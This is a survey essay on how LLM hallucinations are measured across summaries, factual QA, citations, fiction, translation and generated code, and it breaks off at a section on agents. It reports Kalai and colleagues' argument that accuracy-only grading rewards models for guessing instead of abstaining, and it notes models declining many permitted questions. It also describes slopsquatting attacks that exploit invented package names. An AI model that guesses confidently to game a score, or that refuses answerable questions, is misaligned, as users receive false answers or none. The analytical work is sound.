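| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Judges' errors could explain this pattern. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence of a long summary, the minimum falls to zero while the mean barely moves, so the mean could look better even if the annotators were perfectly strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge would have to err for this to happen. The threshold was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and on the other two benchmarks no error rate below 50% would be enough. They then labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that all five judges had error rates below these thresholds.

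All five judges flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that the benchmarks labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. In a sample, 61 of the 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged really were unfaithful.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. HaluEval has the clearest result, but Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, so its result can't show much about how people judge. Its "faithful" summaries also come from a news dataset known for stray website text, which would explain many of the errors. On AggreFact-Other, the other benchmark where all five judges agree, 54% of the sentences in the hand-labelled sample were fragments or otherwise unclear. The gaps on the remaining two benchmarks are small, but in a simulation, a gap of 0.03 could arise even if 60% of the labels on AggreFact-CNN followed an averaging rule.

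In a follow-up that avoided some of these problems, Zhang and colleagues took two benchmarks with human labels for individual sentences and split each sentence into smaller claims. The mean fitted the human labels better for every judge on both benchmarks. Annotators had accepted one sentence that referred to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and another in which a resolution passed with "unanimous support", although the source reported only that the ayes had it. But when 20 sentences with a claim that all five judges had rejected were checked by hand, only nine contained a real error, so the judges' mistakes may account for a good part of this gap.

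One of the nine confirmed errors may have a cause other than averaging. A sentence called a genetic disorder "rare", which the source never did. The disorder is in fact rare, so the detail is Out-Dependent in VeriGray's terms, and an annotator who let it pass may have been using background knowledge. The proof about judge errors does not rule this out, because it assumes that those errors are random, and they would not be if the judge were consistently stricter than the annotators about outside knowledge. The study is good evidence that human labels often depart from the strict rule, but weaker evidence that averaging is the whole cause.

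*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked human labels more directly. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked two older sets of news summaries for hallucinations, and two reviewers examined cases where the models and the labels did not all agree. When both models flagged a summary the original annotators had passed, the reviewers sided with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models passed a summary the original label marked as hallucinated, the reviewers sided with the models in 27 of 40. The original annotators seem to have missed errors and flagged some sound summaries. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and saw the models' reasons before deciding, which probably raised these figures.

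When a benchmark treats human labels as truth, a detector can lose points for flagging a real error. If annotators overlook a wrong date and the detector catches it, the benchmark records a false alarm. A lenient detector that overlooks the same date scores higher, and a model trained on those labels may learn to be equally lenient. Labels for each sentence or span would reduce the problem, since the benchmark could then apply the strict rule itself.

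Two detectors can have the same overall accuracy on RAGTruth but make different kinds of errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with cheaper models that return only a label and a probability. On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, gpt-6-sol and one of the cheaper models, Perplexity Decider, both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. But gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and flagged 28.8% of those the annotators had judged sound, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. Some of gpt-6-sol's roughly 500 false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed, and others may be harmless details that it treated too strictly, but the scores can't distinguish between them.

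### When to allow background

Strict rules are easiest to justify when a summary is used in place of the original record. Suppose a patient's notes list the drug metformin but no diagnosis, and the summary adds that the patient has type 2 diabetes. That is a reasonable guess, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. Even if the guess were right, the summary would misreport what the notes contain, and the next doctor might not think to check them.

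Clinical researchers have set strict rules for what counts as supported. The annotation prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical notes, makes the note the only source of truth and rules out clinical knowledge and plausible inference. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), another clinical study, counts partly supported text as unfaithful. By that standard, about 38% of the passages written by each of two small models failed. That figure combines partial and missing support, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were slight.

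Similar reasoning applies to law and finance, though there is less direct evidence. A lawyer who asks about a contract's late-payment terms may need to know that it has none. An answer that gives the statutory interest rate could be correct and still hide their absence. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the prompt for summaries of EU legal texts also forbade information from outside the document.

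Background is much easier to defend when readers need it to follow the document. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examined 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the reviews' own authors. Annotators classed 44% of the 2,740 sentences as explanations that went beyond the abstract, and they could not match 66% of those explanations to any sentence in it. A strict check against the abstract would therefore flag about 29% of all sentences, even though experts wrote them to help patients understand.

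Some of that material may not be outside knowledge. Of the 1,213 explanatory sentences, 512 describe methods or results, which probably come from the full review. If the full review were the reference, a strict rule would presumably flag far fewer sentences. But it would still flag definitions and general background, which patients need if a summary uses words like "bronchodilator".

In many cases, the model's instructions determine whether outside knowledge is allowed. RAGTruth's question-answering prompt required answers to come strictly from the passages, so even a true addition broke the rules, whereas explaining a technical term in a SciNews summary was in keeping with the prompt. If the instructions don't address the question, a strict rule seems the safer default for records, contracts and accounts, and a more permissive one makes sense for explanations for the public. Labels such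 as Out-Dependent and "implicit_true" let a developer apply either rule to the same annotations.

A permissive rule still requires someone to check the additions, since a false definition can mislead a patient as badly as a false result. You and Guo built a detector that does this. A classifier first decides whether each sentence simplifies the abstract or adds an explanation. The detector checks simplifications against the abstract alone, and explanations against the abstract plus passages retrieved from medical reference works. It then combines the two average scores:

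> score = (s × n_s + e × n_e) ÷ (n_s + n_e)

Here s and e are the average scores for simplifications and explanations, and n_s and n_e are the numbers of sentences of each kind. The first step is hard even for people, since the annotators' agreement on which sentences were explanations was only 0.43. The last step gives partial credit, as lenient annotators may. In a summary of ten sentences, one completely false explanation lowers the score by at most a tenth, so a developer would have to check the lowest sentence score as well as the average to catch it.

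## Factual questions without a document: wrong answers, abstention and professional standards

Users often ask a model questions without supplying a document. Graders then check its answers against real-world facts, and a model that lacks an answer can abstain instead of guessing. Graders must decide how to score abstentions, and their choice can reverse the ranking of two models even if everyone agrees which answers are wrong.

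### Grading a short answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question has a single indisputable answer, and the questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Ideally, a model would answer as many questions correctly as it can and not attempt those it isn't confident about.

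Some replies don't fit these grades. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The benchmark grades "28.0" as incorrect and "25" as partially correct, a grade that SimpleQA lacks. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), which applies SimpleQA's format to language-specific questions, treats an incomplete reply as not attempted if it contradicts nothing. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, counts incomplete replies as incorrect. So "25" might count as an abstention in one paper and an error in another.

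### Wrong out of how many?

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and 16 wrong, and abstains on 4. Model B gets 40 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 42. Their "hallucination rates" depend on the denominator.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 16 ÷ 100 = 16% | 18 ÷ 100 = 18% |
| Attempted questions | 16 ÷ 96 = 16.7% | 18 ÷ 58 = 31% |
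| Questions not answered correctly | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 18 ÷ 60 = 30% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly shows how often someone who asks such questions will get a false answer. The share of attempted questions answered wrongly shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. A is better on both. The bottom row covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and A looks far worse there because it abstained on just 4 of its 20 such questions.

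Researchers use all three denominators. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, equate the hallucination rate with wrong answers out of all questions. SimpleQA has two main measures, as Bang and colleagues explain: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Subtracting the latter from 100% gives the middle row of the table. SimpleQA also combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.82 for A and 0.51 for B. AA-Omniscience uses the formula in the bottom row:

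> hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions.

That formula is still useful if a developer wants a model for questions much harder than those in the test, where the model's behaviour when it can't answer matters more than how many questions it can answer. On 100 questions that neither model could answer, A would give 80 wrong answers and B only 30, assuming each behaved as it did on the test questions it couldn't answer. But for questions like those in the test, nobody would be better off with B.

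The same reversal happens with real models. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four models in February 2026, and the models' scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and 30% wrong. Their error rates are nearly equal when measured over all questions. Claude's is higher over attempted questions, at about 45% compared with 28%, but Gemini's is higher over questions not answered correctly, at about 97% compared with 48%.

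SimpleQA now mostly tests which facts a model can produce without searching. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, and an estimated 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, so it can measure little further improvement in models that can search.

### The latest scores on AA-Omniscience

The questions in AA-Omniscience are harder and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer them without tools. The benchmark's main score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions, and abstentions count as zero. When it was released in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

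Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate by the formula above is about 57%, because those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

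The 2025 leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8. Those figures imply that it answered about 31% of all questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 49%. The 2026 leader is slightly worse by that rate, even though it gives far fewer false answers on a harder set of questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third lowest, at 8%, so it must decline almost every question it can't answer. A model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than correct ones. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% but gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 correct ones.

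Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models not to abstain on *SimpleQA Verified*, which uses a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. When Epoch AI asked the questions without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so an accuracy score would have reflected the models' willingness to answer as much as their knowledge. Telling models not to abstain suits a test of knowledge, but the results can't show whether a model would admit ignorance to a user.

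### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, first set out their explanation of hallucination in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Part of it concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns, so it must have seen the date to know it. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

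Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" about those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that was minimal. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they favour models that guess.

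Ranking models by accuracy can favour the less careful one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and left 2.6% unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

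### Stating a confidence target

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose to put a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then:

> p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the penalties for three targets and the expected score from answering for a model that is 80% likely to be right.

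| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 |

The preprint wrongly lists the penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence target of 0.75 as 2, which the 2026 version corrects. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, which implies a target of 0.5, but models are prompted only to be confident and aren't given that target. A model that answered only when it was 90% sure would be following the prompt but would lose points for being too cautious.

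Error penalties are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to tell the model what the penalty is, and to do this in mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests that developers can ignore.

One test of the effect used SimpleQA and a simple check against hallucination. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improved all four models' scores.

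However, the check helped whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. The penalty alone made the check worth adopting, which weakens the case that models have to be told about it. Without the check, though, mentioning the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the stated penalty was zero, but there they replaced it with a procedure that picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so that result doesn't show that abstaining helps.

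### Objections to confidence targets

A target only works if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by refusing every question, so they still guessed too often even with the penalties stated. Penalties also do little to prevent errors that a model makes with full confidence, such as those Kim and colleagues found by rewording questions.

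Models seem to detect some gaps in their knowledge more easily than others. Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has seen some trace of an obscure paper, which leads it to guess. If so, abstaining on invented items is weak evidence that a model will also abstain on obscure facts.

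Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow the target in a benchmark and still guess when a user leaves it out. They also accept that errors differ in severity. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for an elevator. A developer who knows how much harm each error would do could choose t accordingly, but a general-purpose chatbot receives both kinds of question, often without information about how the user will use the answer.

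The three grades also leave no natural place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1963". This may be more useful than either "1963" or "I don't know", but a grader has to treat it as one or the other. A separate calibration score wouldn't solve the problem because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that was always wrong but always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

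Epoch AI's decision to forbid abstention fits the proposal. A target of zero means the model should make its best guess, and stating that target makes clear what the score measures.

### What lawyers and doctors need

A correct short answer is often not enough for professional work, because someone else has to rely on it and check it. In law, an answer needs an authority that exists and supports the point. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes how lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they believed were real. Looking up a case's name can expose an invented one, but a real case cited for something the court never decided is harder to catch, because someone has to read the judgment.

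HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues that requires citations, tests for both failures. Its 950 opening questions include 250 on law, most of them from an earlier study of legal research tools, and 250 on medicine, which a model wrote from published clinical guidelines. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The judge takes up to five claims from each reply, searches the web for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. An older method of checking claims relied on short extracts from search results, which may omit the relevant passage.

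| Model | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |

Each percentage is the share of checked claims that failed. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Search helped much more in medicine than in law, where it didn't help GPT-5.2 at all. The reason for this difference is not obvious.

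Search is better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share not supported by their source from 73.8% to 51.6%. The judge's verdicts on support are also less certain. On about 120 claims from these questions, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, compared with 97.0% on whether the reference was right.

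A test with single questions would miss the errors that a model repeats or adds later in a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply came back in later ones, and the error rates in law rose as the conversation went on. A model's earlier replies are part of its input, so a lawyer who asks a follow-up question about an invented case may get more detail about it.

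HalluHard uses another denominator, the number of claims that the judge can extract and verify. Refusals contain no such claims, so they don't affect the rate. Omissions don't affect it either, though they can be dangerous in medicine. For example, a model would have a hallucination rate of zero if it gave the correct dose of ibuprofen and cited a guideline that supports it, but left out the warning for people with stomach ulcers.

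A grader can catch an omission only by knowing what the answer should have contained. According to Artificial Analysis, physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. Such a rubric can require an answer to include a warning or a referral to emergency care.

Artificial Analysis has a 120-task version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. It grades each piece of work with a rubric and checks it against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Only a material hallucination triggers this rule, so the judges have to assess how serious an error is as well as whether a statement is true.

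### The date of the reference

HalluHard's medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023, so that the guidelines would probably be in models' training data. But if a health authority changed its advice in 2025, a claim that accurately cites the 2022 version could pass HalluHard's check even though doctors should no longer follow that version. A medical claim needs a source that supports it and is still in force. The same is true in law, where a later court can overrule a case that fully supports the claim.

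SimpleQA avoids the problem by using only questions whose answers shouldn't change. That makes grading easier, but it excludes much of what people ask about, such as benefits, prices and officeholders. Jackson and colleagues prefer recent sources and add details such as version numbers to their questions. They estimate that fewer than 2% of their original questions had answers that first became public in 2025. They accept that this slightly disadvantages models with older training data, because they want to reward up-to-date knowledge.

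The correct answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" was Keir Starmer throughout 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 it was Andy Burnham. A detector using an answer key from 2025 would then flag the current answer and pass the outdated one. The key therefore needs a date, which for a live chatbot should be the date of the question. Bang and colleagues would call a model that still answered "Starmer" outdated rather than hallucinating. That distinction helps a developer find the cause, but the user has still received a false answer. If the model had said that Starmer was prime minister as of 2025, its claim would have been true, though not very helpful.

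In 2026, for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. It scored timeliness and consistency separately from factual accuracy. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave answers that did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. Because there were only 22 questions, the results are better evidence that these errors occur than of how common they are.

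Asking the same question every day also reveals errors that a single test could miss. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a benchmark run only on Monday will miss the error.

Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Prescription charges show why this matters. Many patients in England pay them, while patients in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland do not, so whether "prescriptions are free" is true depends on where the user lives. If the user doesn't mention where that is, the chatbot has to cover both cases or ask in order to answer correctly.

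## Fiction, translation, code and agent actions

A grader can check an answer to a factual question against the facts, but many other outputs make no claims about the world. A story describes events that never happened, a translation repeats what someone else wrote, and a program or a mouse click carries out an action. Models can still hallucinate in all of these, but a detector has to check them against something more specific than general facts about the world.

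### Stories

A user who asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper called Ines knows that she is invented. A detector that flagged every unsupported claim would flag almost every sentence of the story. It works better to use the story so far as the reference and flag only contradictions. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the claim that Ines has a brother is unknown when it first appears, so it isn't a hallucination. The claim then becomes part of the reference, and a later chapter that makes Ines an only child contradicts it.

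In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions of this kind. They gave each model 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM judge, o4-mini, then picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. Most of the errors were in factual details or the timeline.

| Model | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
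|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long. GPT-4o's stories also fell far short of the length the prompts asked for, a failure to follow instructions that counting contradictions doesn't detect. Li and colleagues also rank the models by the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors. This score rewards length as well as consistency, so a 9,000-word story with one contradiction scores higher than a 1,200-word story with none.

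The error rates look surprisingly low, at about one contradiction in every eleven of GPT-5's stories, but the judge may have missed some. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) used only stories under 1,200 words because even the best models did poorly at finding plot holes in long ones.

The judge may also have flagged things that aren't errors. In one example from Li and colleagues, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card, which could be a deliberate part of the plot in a thriller. In another, a woman in Victorian London texts on her iPhone. That is a mistake in a historical novel but not in a comedy about time travel, so judging it requires knowing what kind of story the user wanted. In a third, John goes to the cinema "yesterday" and tells his colleagues this morning about last night's film, which doesn't seem contradictory.

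A claim-by-claim check can miss some errors in summaries of stories. In an example from *Finding Flawed Fictions*, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to give chase while asleep. The story supports both remaining claims, so the error appears only when someone reads them together.

Stories about real people need the real world as a second reference. A novelist may invent a conversation between Churchill and his driver, and few readers will take it for a record. But if the model adds a historical note saying that the driver wrote the conversation down in his diary, it has made a claim about the world, and a detector should check it. A story in which a living politician takes a bribe is a harder case. Some readers may believe it whatever the label says, especially if it uses real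 dates and places, so a developer might reasonably flag it even though the user asked for fiction. (Readers who know a place may also object to details, such as the wrong food at a wedding, that contradict nothing in the story.)

Some researchers see value in models' tendency to invent, including Sui and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is subtitled "The surprising value of large language model hallucinations". Fiction requires invention, since a model that could write only supported statements couldn't write a story. But models also invent where readers don't expect it. The same ability that lets a model make up a convincing lighthouse for a story lets it make up a convincing court case, and lawyers have been fined for citing such cases. Invention is a problem when the reader doesn't know which parts the model made up.

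### Translations

Evaluators check a translation against its source text, even where the source is wrong, and use knowledge of the world only to interpret it. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) defines a hallucination as a translation containing information completely unrelated to the input, and an omission as one that leaves out some of the input. A mistranslation gets part of the source wrong. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) gives the example of "misto quente", a Brazilian ham-and-cheese toastie, which a literal translation turns into "hot mix". Readers won't know what is in the sandwich, but the model hasn't invented anything. The translation benchmark *Cultivar* (2026) also lists mistranslated, omitted and added content as separate errors.

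*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) uses an older set of German–English translations in which 323 count as hallucinations and 1,044 as less severe errors. Counting every error as a hallucination would raise the total to 1,367, more than four times as many.

Human translators also deliberately add things to help readers, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work for the translation company Language Weaver, found in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* that language models also make such additions. "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner" in Italian, and "NSW" became "New South Wales". *PETra* (2025), a collection of such additions, includes "5 degree" changed to "5 degree Celsius". This addition helps readers if the writer meant Celsius but misleads them if the writer meant Fahrenheit.

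Vasileva and Sim contrast these with a Dutch translation of a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", in which the model replaced "its" with "North Korea's". They class this as a hallucination because the source sentence names no country. Judged against the whole article, the addition would have been much like "Al's shop" if the rest of the text had made clear that the program was North Korea's.

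They also tested a detector that matches words in the translation to words in the source and flags any two or more consecutive words without a match. On 197 English–Italian segments, it flagged 17 of the 22 that contained small inventions, but also 59 of the others, for a precision of 22%. In the five it missed, the invention was a single word, as when the translation called a hotel's "view of the sea" breathtaking. Only three of the 59 false alarms were explicitation in the strict sense. Many of the rest came from faulty matching or ordinary differences between languages, such as a three-word Italian phrase for the English "get". Explicitation may cause more false alarms now, since the segments came from 2023 models and the examples with Al's shop and New South Wales came from newer ones.

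Adaptation can go further than adding a word. *Be My Cheese?* (2025) counts a model's change of "Singles Day" to "Pepero Day", a Korean holiday, as a success for readers in Korea. That change seems right in an advertisement, but it would misinform readers in a news report about Singles Day sales in China, so a detector must take into account the translation's purpose.

### What the Alibaba study counted

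In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on translation from English into 11 languages. They report hallucination rates from 33% to nearly 58%, with one model at 84%. These figures do not mean that a third or more of ordinary translations contain hallucinations.

The researchers first had four models translate about 4 million sentences each. Three LLM judges looked for hallucinations among the 16 million translations, and professional linguists checked the candidates. They confirmed 5,435, or about one in 3,000. The 17 models then translated the source texts of these hallucinations, so every text in the test had already made at least one model hallucinate. In the unselected data, the rate was highest for texts of under 50 characters, but still only about 0.24%.

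Wu and colleagues counted four kinds of output:

- text left in the source language
- text in the wrong target language
- invented additions
- meaningless repetition

They did not count omissions or ordinary mistranslations. One Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" added the invented detail that the speaker bought the box on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace.

Wrong-language output made up 69% of the failures collected from GPT-4o-mini, so a simple language identifier might catch most of its failures without comparing meanings. But such a check can misidentify the language of short texts. One of the paper's examples is a heading about small arms that a model supposedly translated into Chinese instead of Japanese, but the characters it used are also correct Japanese.

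GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o ranked best, all between 33% and 34%, but the ranking also needs some caution because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were two of the three judges. However, the judges agreed well with the linguists on the original failures, at 94% for invented additions and over 99% for the other kinds.

All 11 target languages have plenty of training data, and models do much worse with languages that have little. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were common in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, and that in many cases a model hallucinated throughout the entire set of medical conversations. Some outputs were random, some were on topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. For translation between Bangla and Sylheti, *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using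 Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) reports hallucination rates of roughly 13% to 17%. Its annotators also counted "semantically inconsistent" content, which seems to include mistranslations, so the gap between those rates and 0.24% is partly due to the different criterion.

### One question for three tasks

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, an earlier competition to build hallucination detectors. Its organizers collected 4,000 outputs from models of the time: 1,500 translations into English, 1,500 dictionary definitions and 1,000 paraphrases. Whatever the task, five annotators judged whether each output contained only information that the reference supported. For a translation or definition, the reference was an example of a correct answer.

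This criterion is broader than the usual one for translation. The guidelines class "The study of trees" as a hallucination when the reference is "The worship of trees", although in a translation that could be just a mistranslation. Omissions don't count as hallucinations, so if the reference is "I can't do it alone. You have to help me", an output with only the first sentence passes.

On about 30% of the outputs, the annotators split three to two. They might disagree, for example, about whether "cigarette" covers anything a person can roll up and smoke or only tobacco. The average share of annotators who saw a hallucination was highest for definitions, lower for translations and lowest for paraphrases. Annotators rarely agreed that a paraphrase was a hallucination. Mickus and colleagues suspect that definitions are harder for models because the input doesn't contain all the information they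 need. The models may have made fewer errors when paraphrasing, so the difference is not good evidence that the question works less well for paraphrases.

The best detectors got 81% and 85% of the verdicts right in the competition's two tracks. A detector that was always right on the clear cases and guessed on the split ones would get about 85%. The labels may have left little room for improvement, since a three-to-two majority could easily have gone the other way with different annotators.

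*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided better data for translation. It contains 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated spans.

### Code and invented packages

Code is easier to check because much of what it refers to either exists or doesn't. Importing a package (a bundle of ready-made code) implies that the package exists, and calling a function implies that the function does. A detector can look up the package in a public registry or run the program and see whether the call fails. A program that uses only real functions can still sort invoices from newest to oldest when the user wanted the opposite. That is an ordinary bug, which testing can find. If the model also wrote a comment saying that the code puts the oldest invoice first, the comment would be a false claim about the code.

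Invented packages are also a security risk. An attacker can publish malware under the invented name, and a developer who follows the model's suggestion then installs it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

The best recent measurement of how often models invent software packages is in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which repeated a 2024 study with the same prompts and five newer models. In the 2024 study, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov found rates between 3.6% and 5.0% in nearly 200,000 responses, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the rest. Open models therefore improved a lot, but commercial ones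 hardly improved, since their best rate in 2024 was already 3.6%. The old prompts may also have been in the newer models' training data, which could have lowered their rates.

The choice of denominator reverses a ranking here too. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest share of responses with an invented name (2.2%). It declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts, and those responses contain no packages.

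Even checking whether a package exists requires a rule about dates. Churilov judges each name by whether it existed when the model wrote it, so a name registered a month later still counts as invented. A detector that looked up the name today would accept it, even if an attacker had registered it. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

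A package's name in code can also differ from its name in the registry. Python programs import the image library Pillow as PIL. That import line is correct, but a command to install "pil" would fetch whatever someone has registered under that name. Churilov therefore accepts a name that appears only in import lines if it belongs to a real package, and otherwise checks it against the registry. An earlier version of the study lacked this rule and listed 127 names as invented by all five models. The new list has 104, and 26 of the old entries were correct import lines.

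Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, use a stricter criterion. Their detector looks up each name, then uses a classifier to judge whether an existing package looks like a poor imitation of a well-known one. In 300 prompts to models that run on a user's own computer, half of the names it flagged were already registered, including "pil". These packages exist, but they are probably not the ones the code needs. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts a package from the wrong ecosystem as a hallucination, such as a JavaScript package in a Python program. Either study's rate would be higher than Churilov's on the same code, so a developer can't compare the figures directly.

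### Agents and the missing button

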